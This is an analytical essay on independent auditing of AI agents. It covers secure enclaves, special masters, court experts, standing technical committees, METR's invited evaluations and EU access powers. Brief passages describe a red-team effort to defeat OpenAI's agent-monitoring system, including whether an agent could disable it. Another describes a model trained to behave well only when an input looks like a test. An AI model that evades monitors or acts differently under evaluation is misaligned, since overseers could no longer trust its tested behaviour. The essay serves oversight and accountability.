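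Without attestation, an expert has to detect a swapped model from its behaviour. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, probes limited to a model's yes-or-no predictions could not tell swapped answers from honest ones. Comparing many runs works better, but only if the models differ noticeably on the test. If the audited model pays 5 percent of doctored invoices and the one serving customers pays 10 percent, the expert would need about 430 runs of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the second model paid 6 percent, the expert would need about 8,100 runs of each.

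A hash reveals any change to a model, but it doesn't show whether the change is dangerous. A developer that updates its model every week would need to repeat the audit every week or explain why the old result still applies. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on AI verification, nevertheless identifies proof of the model version as commercially useful and technically feasible with current methods. A customer like the wholesaler could reasonably demand this proof first.

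### Broken enclaves and bad questions

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chipmaker, because the enclave's lowest software layers are closed and anyone who obtained the maker's certification keys could forge attestations. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using chips from two makers makes it harder to fake a result that both attest, since a forger would have to break both, but a thief could still steal the weights or the tests by breaking either one.

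Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. Some attacks infer secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, some interrupt the enclave at chosen moments, and others give the processor false information about where its data is stored. An attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so an evaluator can refuse to use a chip without the latest fixes. This check doesn't protect against unreported flaws.

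The software around the chip can fail too. Meta uses enclaves so that WhatsApp can summarise messages without Meta being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems in this system. Eight were serious and could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. An enclave meant to hold a frontier model's weights should have a similar independent review before anyone loads them.

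An enclave hides the tests from the developer's staff but not from the model, which has to read them. A developer could train its model to behave well whenever an invoice looks like a test, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. The expert's best defence is to use invoices that look exactly like real ones.

Even a secure test can measure the wrong behavior. Gemini's evaluators tested whether the model would produce harmful content, and the wholesaler could not learn from a good score on that test whether an agent pays thieves. A test of that would need an enclave containing the scaffold and the same simulated systems as the review room.

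The agreement should also allow for follow-up questions. If the agent paid 3 of 50 invoices, the expert will want to know what those three had in common. If every new program needed another 28-minute approval, 20 follow-ups would take more than nine hours of meetings. The two sides could instead agree at the start that the expert may change the invoices freely and receive the full log of any run in which the agent paid.

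## Special masters, neutral experts and standing technical committees

Long before secure enclaves existed, courts protected both sides' secrets by appointing one trusted person to see everything and report only the conclusions. In the payment case, this neutral could read the developer's scaffold code, other customers' logs and the expert's doctored invoices, then tell both sides only that the approval check ignores account numbers. A neutral can also follow up a surprising result the same afternoon, without another round of code approvals. But everyone else has to trust the neutral's competence as well as their discretion.

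### Two federal rules

A master, or special master, takes over part of a judge's work, such as supervising discovery. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge may appoint one for tasks the parties have agreed to, or for work before or after trial that no available judge can do effectively and on time. A judge needs a stronger reason to let a master hear evidence at trial without the parties' consent, such as an exceptional condition or a difficult calculation of damages.

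The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 53. Masters*, which has almost the same wording, sets out the procedure. Any party may suggest candidates. A master must meet the same conflict-of-interest standard as a judge, unless the parties and the court accept a conflict that the master has disclosed. A federal judge may not hear a case while owning even one share in a party, so an AI expert with stock in the developer would need the consent of the parties and the court. The appointing order must also state when, if ever, the master may speak privately with the judge or with one side. In a software case, the master will probably want to question the developer's engineers without the wholesaler listening.

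The master files a report and sends every party a copy. The parties have 21 days to object, and the judge then decides any disputed finding afresh, unless the parties agreed earlier to give the master's view more weight. The court sets the fee and divides it according to the amount at stake, the parties' means and who was more responsible for the need for a master. At $600 an hour, 40 hours on the wholesaler's case would cost $24,000, about half the sum in dispute, so a judge would have to keep the task narrow.

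*Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses* of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint a neutral expert as a witness rather than as a deputy judge. The judge may do so at a party's request or on the court's own initiative, after giving the parties a chance to argue against it. The expert must tell the parties of any findings, and either side may question the expert under oath. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert's fee in the shares the court sets, and they may still call their own experts. The rule does not address conflicts of interest or private contact with the expert, so the judge should cover both in the appointment order.

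Judges seldom use this power, and in 1993 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, investigated why. Sidak (2013), who had served as a court-appointed expert himself, still called such appointments "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. One concern is that jurors will defer to an expert the judge has chosen. Carolina Academic Press' *Court-Appointed Experts* quotes the rule's drafters, who feared that these experts could acquire "an aura of infallibility". The judge may therefore decide not to tell the jury who appointed the expert.

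### The breath-test machine

In the drunk-driving case *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. The Supreme Court of New Jersey appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to examine the machine's secret software. Draeger, the machine's maker, was not a party at first and refused to provide the source code, so King had to rely on black-box tests, in which the machine measured samples with a known alcohol content.

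The court had also told King to designate an independent expert, but he decided he didn't need one, according to NJ Laws News' *Alcotest breath machine* (2008). He heard four months of testimony from eleven witnesses for the State and two experts for the drivers. In February 2007 he found the machine reliable, though he recommended changes.

Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back to King for a review of the code. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's order in *State v. Chun* (2007) let the drivers propose an independent software firm at their own expense. If Draeger objected, it had five days to name another, and King would choose if the two sides couldn't agree. This is a good way to select a neutral, because neither side can stall the review by rejecting every candidate. The firm had 90 days to report after it received the code.

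Two independent testing firms eventually evaluated the code. The court considered four main issues:

| Issue | How it came out | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| The program ran out of room for readings (a buffer overflow) | Draeger's own expert identified it | A real error: fix it and recalculate affected results |
| Someone had switched off the detection of catastrophic errors | The code review | Switch it back on; no sign that it had produced a wrong result |
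| The program raised some fuel-cell readings | Draeger's programmer revealed it in testimony | Acceptable, but recalibrate machines every six months |
| The program gave later parts of a breath more weight | The code review | Acceptable |

The overflow could have led a court to convict an innocent driver. The Alcotest takes two readings of each breath, one with infrared light and one with a fuel cell. If the first two breaths disagree too much, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings. The program had room for only four and lost the second fuel-cell reading. The machine reports the lowest reading, so if the lost one was the lowest, it reported the next lowest instead. For example, if the lost reading was 0.079 and the next lowest was 0.081, the machine would drop the third decimal and report 0.08, the legal limit, instead of 0.07.

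The fuel-cell adjustment is more worrying for anyone who relies on a code review, because both independent reviewers missed it. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age, so the machine starts to read low. The program could compensate by raising the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two readings. With an infrared reading of 0.100 and a fuel-cell reading of 0.092, it could add up to 0.002. The reviewers learned of the adjustment only because King summoned the programmer, Brian Shaffer, who mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The court accepted the adjustment as sound but noted that it undercut Draeger's marketing, which had promised two independent measurements.

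Before anyone read the code, the hearings revealed a different problem that probably affected more drivers than the overflow did. The State had told Draeger to double the permitted difference between readings, which almost eliminated third tests. The court restored the old limit and excluded results that fell outside it.

The court approved the machine in March 2008, subject to conditions. Only Draeger could change the software, each printed result had to identify the software version, and the public had to receive detailed notice of any revision. Draeger also had to offer training to defence lawyers. The parties asked for an independent firm to review all future versions, but the court declined for the time being.

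In 2018, after another special master's inquiry, the court ruled that failing to use a properly certified thermometer during calibration undermined the approved machine's reliability, according to the opinion published by New Jersey Courts. Reading the source code would not have revealed this calibration mistake. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* records that the State had to return to court over a replacement when Draeger discontinued the 7110. Courts can manage one new model every decade or two, but an AI agent may change more than that in a month.

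### The defence's own expert

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the appeals division of New Jersey's Superior Court instead gave access to an expert working for one side. Prosecutors accused Pickett of murder after two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City. Part of their evidence came from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixture of DNA. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the program's 170,000 lines of source code as a trade secret. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read them all.

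Cybergenetics offered the defence an inspection, but on much harsher terms than a typical review room's. The expert would work under video surveillance, take notes only by hand and surrender them afterwards, and face an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The company later dropped its claim to the notes but kept most of the other terms. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he also couldn't run the code, and that a rigorous inspection would require running it.

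The trial judge denied the defence's request for broader access, but the appeals court reversed that decision and held that the defence could have the code, bug reports, change logs and testing documents under a suitable protective order. A defendant must first show a particular need. The judge should then consider the basis for the request, how specific it is, and how well an order could protect the company.

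Earlier code reviews influenced the court. Adams had examined FST, a DNA program that New York City used in thousands of prosecutions. According to a brief from the technology group Upturn, he found that the code did not implement the methods described in the program's validation studies. The court also cited errors in a third program, STRmix. STRmix (2021) disputed several of the supporting briefs' statements about that program. Upturn also pointed out that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited to validate it, a point that applies directly to agents.

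The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TrueAllele was reliable, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

An expert who works for one side has a strong reason to keep looking for flaws and knows which ones would help the client, but may also exaggerate. In *Chun*, the drivers' expert alleged thousands of programming errors, and the court dismissed most of them as matters of style. A neutral expert has less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to keep investigating a function that looks slightly odd.

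*Chun* doesn't show that either kind of inspector is better at finding flaws. Draeger's own expert found the worst flaw, and Draeger's programmer disclosed the adjustment that the independent reviewers had missed. The special master helped most by making the programmer answer questions. Whoever inspects the wholesaler's agent should have the same power to question the engineers who built it.

The wholesaler could reasonably ask for both its own expert and a neutral. Its own expert can read the scaffold code under a protective order, because the secrets in it belong mostly to the developer. A neutral is better for material the wholesaler should not see at all, such as other customers' invoices.

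### Committees that stay for years

A committee with a long appointment can follow a product as it changes. The 2002 antitrust judgment against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the committee's success to its presence on Microsoft's premises, its interviews with staff, its access to source code and its own product tests. These reasons are plausible, though some of the paper's contributors work for companies that would benefit from a strong committee at Google, including the rival search engine DuckDuckGo.

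The Microsoft committee's findings were not admissible in court, so the government had to prove any violation with its own evidence. The judgment was originally set to last five years, but the court extended it to 2011, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce accurate technical documents for competitors.

Judge Amit Mehta ordered a similar committee for Google after ruling that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The order also covers generative AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). That would include a chatbot such as Gemini but probably not an agent that pays invoices.

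The committee has five members. PYMNTS reports that the Justice Department recommended Tammy Savage as chair, a coalition of states chose Gerry Campbell, and Google chose John Abowd. These three then selected Dirk Bergemann and CJ Saretto, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. The members can demand documents from Google, investigate complaints and audit the security of competitors that receive its data. They advise the federal and state governments that sued Google, but only those governments can enforce the judgment. Google pays for the members, their staff and their equipment, but the governments approve the budget.

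The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes the technical committee's slow start. Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January, but they could not begin work until they had signed agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, which took until 30 March. The agreement on access to source code and algorithms was still a draft in May. The judgment lasts six years, and Mehta expected that setting up the committee and its procedures would take the first year.

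Google's responses also varied. On 2 April the governments passed on the committee's request to interview a security specialist, and more than a month later Google had not named one. On 27 April the committee used its formal power to demand documents about Google's licensing agreements, and Google delivered the first batch in four days. The two requests were different, but a standing neutral should clearly have the right to demand material by a set deadline.

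A dispute then arose over other companies' secrets. Google may object to any of the committee's recommendations, but some of them will rest on confidential information from its competitors. A court order published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) describes the difficulty of letting Google object while keeping that information confidential. May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta decided in June that Google deserved more information about the committee. A neutral in the payment case would have the same problem if the developer wanted to see the bank records behind an unfavourable finding.

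It is too early to judge the committee's results. In May the governments expected competitors to start receiving Google's data no earlier than late 2026. Both sides have appealed, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that by October Google was arguing that the governments' proposals went beyond the court's order.

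### A neutral for AI agents

A standing neutral would suit the parts of the payment case that involve repeated checks or other people's data:

| Question | Who should look | What the others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approval check compare account numbers? | The wholesaler's expert | The relevant lines of code, under the protective order |
| Did the developer redact evidence? | A special master | A ruling on each disputed passage |
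| Did the same thief trick other customers? | A neutral with the real account numbers | The number of matches |
| Does next week's version still pay thieves? | A standing neutral | The version tested, the method and the failure rate |

Redaction is probably the easiest place to start. In the ChatGPT case, the two sides argued for months over logs with more than 19 billion redactions. A master could have compared a random 400 of them with the original text in less than seven hours, at a minute each. If 40 of the 400 hid relevant evidence, the share among all the redactions would probably be between 7 and 13 percent, and the judge could have ordered a new version that week.

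The neutral could keep a private set of fifty doctored invoices and use it to repeat the 100-hour test planned for the review room on each weekly update, finishing before the next one. The neutral would need to replace some invoices regularly and run the tests where the developer can't record them.

Appointing the neutral after the theft would take too long. The first members of Google's committee waited almost ten weeks to start work, and a developer that releases weekly updates would have released nine or ten versions in that time. The wholesaler's contract should therefore name a neutral, or an organisation that will choose one, before anything goes wrong. Spreading the cost over many customers or an insurer would also help with a dispute as small as $48,200.

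Finding someone qualified would be harder than agreeing on the tests. Members and staff of Google's committee may not work for Google or a competitor until a year after they leave. In August the parties proposed a list of competitors that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). For an AI engineer, that rules out many of the most likely employers. Past ties are also hard to avoid. Shopifreaks' *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy* (2026) describes Savage as a former general manager at Microsoft, a Google competitor. An agent developer could pay a neutral's salary during that year through a fund it doesn't control. University researchers and retired engineers would find the restriction easier to accept.

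A neutral also depends on what the developer provides. King approved the Alcotest before he had seen any of its code, and an honest reviewer of an agent could likewise approve a log with missing runs. Evaluators invited by laboratories can only ask for more material, whereas a master can compel testimony at a hearing and investigate missing evidence, as one did in *Waymo v. Uber*, a trade-secret case about self-driving cars. The neutral should collect logs directly from the developer's systems, rather than accept a folder prepared by the developer's lawyers, and check them against the bank's records.

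The hardest problem is that outsiders can't easily check the conclusions. Another technical committee is involved in Google's dispute with the games company Epic over app stores. MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026) reports that this committee accepted Google's plan to list rival app stores on a separate page from its search results. Epic argues that the committee's reasons conflict with the evidence at trial, which it could do because it knew those reasons. If a neutral told the wholesaler only that "the agent complied with its instructions", the wholesaler would have no reasoning to challenge.

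The neutral should therefore publish the method, the number of tests and the version examined, and keep a sealed record that a judge or a second neutral could use to repeat the work. Members of Google's search committee can't be forced to testify about its work, which protects them from harassment but also lets them avoid difficult questions. If a neutral's finding could decide who bears the $48,200 loss, an appointment under Rule 706 would be fairer, because the wholesaler's lawyers could cross-examine the expert.

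## Access by agreement and access by statute

A judge can appoint a special master only once there is a lawsuit. Before then, outsiders can examine a developer's systems only if the developer invites them or a law requires it to give them access. The evaluator METR has published the terms of several invitations. The EU's AI Act shows what a law can require.

### What METR saw

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let one employee each from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research try to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) sets out the terms. The testers could read OpenAI's codebase, its internal documents, and the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system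 covered and whether an agent could disable it, and they found a number of new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's research and security staff received a detailed 61-page report, and the public got a blog post on 22 October. The exercise covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, at least three months before the post. A similar exercise at Anthropic in early 2026 was even more private. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some of METR's own staff could read a redacted version, according to METR (2026).

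METR's longest visit that year was to Anthropic, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

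A company that agrees to an inspection can widen or narrow the access it gives while the work is under way. OpenAI had planned for METR to spend two days on its premises investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI invited the team back twice after its draft reports raised questions about the data. METR and Anthropic had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A party to a lawsuit would have to persuade the judge before dropping such a check.

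| | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's monitoring | Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits | Three weeks | Eleven weeks |
| Evaluators | Three | Two | About 2.5 full-time |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts with reasoning text, and over 70,000 messages between agents | Code, monitor settings, documents, interviews | Internal data and interviews |
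| What the public got | A report, after OpenAI's redactions | A blog post | A report, after Anthropic's redactions |

METR took no payment from either company for the Hugging Face and research assessments, but it accepted free use of their models. It estimates it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, mostly because the transcripts were too long to read without AI help. By contrast, the publishers suing OpenAI had to go to court for one week of free access.

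Developers get this scrutiny only if they invite it. METR's *Updates* page lists eight reviews and tests of particular developers' models or safeguards in 2026, up to 5 November. Six concern Anthropic and two concern OpenAI. METR has also run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it can't require any of them to take part again.

Developers also need a reason to trust outside inspectors with confidential information. METR sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename. In 2026 someone stole one of METR's keys to public models, and attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

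### Reading a redacted report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what was redacted. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the topics it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld topics were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

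METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence, a combined index of benchmark scores, puts the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only the public evidence would therefore still conclude that progress had probably sped up, and that its pace had perhaps doubled.

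METR's range is about as wide as the public one, so the unpublished evidence can't have settled the question. METR concedes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But the public figures are much less useful for identifying the causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and the report doesn't give the figures for separate stages of training that a reader would need to test this.

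The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but the redaction statement reveals only how important the missing evidence was, not which conclusion it supported.

An evaluator who reads both versions of a document can say whether the public one misleads. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate if the central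 estimate was correct, but few readers would have guessed that one of the company's leading measures was within a few hundredths of two.

Three terms made these reports more useful than a redacted document usually is. The first is a statement of what was withheld. In the Hugging Face report, METR could write that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in public, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

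The evaluator should also be free to give its own view of the redactions. After reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR (2025) judged the redactions "justified on balance". A year later it was less comfortable, writing that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. METR's earlier approval is more credible because it was able to publish this concern.

Most importantly, the developer should have no veto over the conclusions. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic, and one was unwelcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

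It would help to have a fourth term, which could require the developer to accept a range in place of an exact figure it wants removed. Suppose an evaluator finds that the wholesaler's agent pays 12 percent of doctored invoices, and the developer wants the figure removed because it would show thieves how often to try. The evaluator could report "between 5 and 20 percent" instead. That range would be of little use to a thief but would still show the wholesaler that it should turn off automatic payments.

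None of this lets a reader check the evaluator's judgment. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra also points out that there are no settled ways yet to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the opposing case that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Both points are sound, and a second evaluator with the same access would partly address them. If two teams read the hidden evidence separately and disagreed, the public would at least know how much the conclusions depended on judgment.

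METR also acknowledges that relying on developers' invitations puts it under pressure, since criticising redactions could lose it access in future. In the Hugging Face report, it says that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR also disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company, and it had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

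In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access to its internal systems similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks, although Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Longer access should make it harder for a company to curate the files evaluators see, but it also gives evaluators more time to become friends with the people they are evaluating.

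### The staff who talk to evaluators

An evaluator depends on employees who are willing to explain things. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, along with reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

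OpenAI commented publicly a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further detail.

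Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. METR was then investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, and Korbak says talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three say Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

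The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid. Other employees may become more careful either way. The three researchers say they fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An access agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty. It should name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss, and promise that nobody will be punished for an honest answer within those limits. For anything else, an employee should be able to ask a named person and get a written answer within a day. If the wholesaler's evaluator asks an engineer why the approval check ignores account numbers, the engineer shouldn't have to guess whether answering could get them fired. Whistleblower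 law may protect some employees who say more than the agreement allows.

### Assurance levels

A "third-party evaluation" can involve two days of access to a chat window or eleven weeks of access to internal data, and customers can't easily compare such evaluations. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage founded AVERI, the evaluator in the Gemini enclave pilot.

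Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, with restricted access, similar to the outside tests that developers already commission. Higher levels involve deeper access and can support greater confidence in the audit. At Level 4, verification is continuous and must remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe this as "treaty-grade", meaning that countries could rely on it to check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI.

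That is a very demanding standard. An auditor would need proof that the logs are complete and that the tested model is the one customers use, and would also need to rule out a second set of machines running another version. METR's 2026 exercises were in-depth, but they would not meet this standard because the developers set their scope and supplied much of their evidence.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the technology for the higher levels isn't ready and want it built before it becomes urgent. Until then, the scale is probably most useful for warning customers about an audit's limits. A customer who reads that an agent passed a Level 1 audit would know not to rely on that audit to catch a dishonest developer.

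### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and puts extra duties on providers of such models. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

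The powers come in a sequence:

1. Ask for information (Article 91). The Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act makes providers keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

2. Test the model (Article 92). The AI Office can do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

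3. Require changes (Article 93). The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before each of these steps, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in which the two will probably bargain a good deal. Four months is too short to judge how the powers work in practice.

Article 92 lists source code but not weights, activations or reasoning text. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them, though a developer could dispute what is appropriate. The three articles also don't provide for unannounced visits to a developer's offices. The Commission has to ask first, which gives a dishonest developer time to prepare.

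The larger gap is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only internally may fall outside it. METR got access to material on such models by invitation. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and the assessment at Anthropic used scores from unreleased models.

The wholesaler also could not call in the AI Office over a misdirected payment of $48,200. The Act allows complaints from "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's model. The agent's developer could complain about the model's owner if it rents the model, but the wholesaler is only a customer. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but one misdirected payment would not prompt an alert, though ten thousand might.

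Article 74(13) sets a separate rule for the source code of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A national authority can see the code only if it needs it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, authorities will have little reason to use this power before December 2027. The Texas judge who refused xAI's request for OpenAI's code reasoned in much the same way as the EU rule.

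Article 78 requires everyone who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty resembles a protective order, but its terms are the same in every case and the developer doesn't draft them.

A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The penalty for misleading answers matters most here because it applies even if the model itself breaks no rule. METR cannot impose comparable penalties. If a developer gave it a doctored spreadsheet, METR could publish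 a complaint and stop working with the company.

### Evaluators and researchers under EU rules

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. The Act itself does not require every developer to admit outside evaluators.

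A developer can skip outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to find one. This second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but it lets the developer judge who is qualified. A public list of rejected applicants, with reasons, would discourage abuse.

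The Code also protects researchers who test a released model. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them if they act responsibly, and normally cannot use their disclosure rules to delay publication for more than 30 business days. By comparison, publication came ten weeks after the OpenAI monitoring exercise ended. The Code's weakness is that signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

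Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives outsiders a right to see a company's internal data. The right applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the outcome and can keep the data secure. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data.

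The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides. A researcher who gets access must publish the results free of charge.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the law applies only to platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't give researchers access to the logs of an agent that pays invoices. A researcher could more plausibly ask a large online marketplace for its records of purchases by shopping agents. Even where the law doesn't apply to AI agents, its procedure is worth copying. An independent body approves the researcher, and a company that objects to a request must offer an alternative.

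### Invitation or legal duty

| | Invitation, as with METR | AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act, approved researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company refuse? | Yes, at any time unless the contract prevents it | Not lawfully, if the request is valid | It can object but must offer an alternative |
| What can outsiders see? | Whatever both sides agree, including unreleased models | What the Commission needs to check compliance or investigate systemic risk | Platform data relevant to systemic risks in the EU |
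| Who controls publication? | Often the developer, through redactions | The Commission, within its duty of confidentiality | The researcher, who must publish but protect secrets |
| What if the company misleads them? | Bad publicity, or a claim for breach of contract | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A fine of up to 1 percent of turnover for misleading the Commission, and up to 6 percent for breaking the law's main duties |

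The legal route works better against a developer that refuses to cooperate, but the public may learn less from it. Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to publish what it finds. A wholesaler in Ohio that wants to know whether its agent is safe could learn more from a redacted METR report than from a thorough EU investigation that ends in a private settlement. Mowshowitz suggests another legal route for Americans, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence behind METR's assessment.

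The same people may carry out inspections under both agreements and statute. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, and because it is funded by donations, it should be easier to appoint than a firm that developers pay. But the Commission's experts must be independent of AI providers, so the Commission would have to decide whether METR's $400,000 of free model use is compatible with that requirement.

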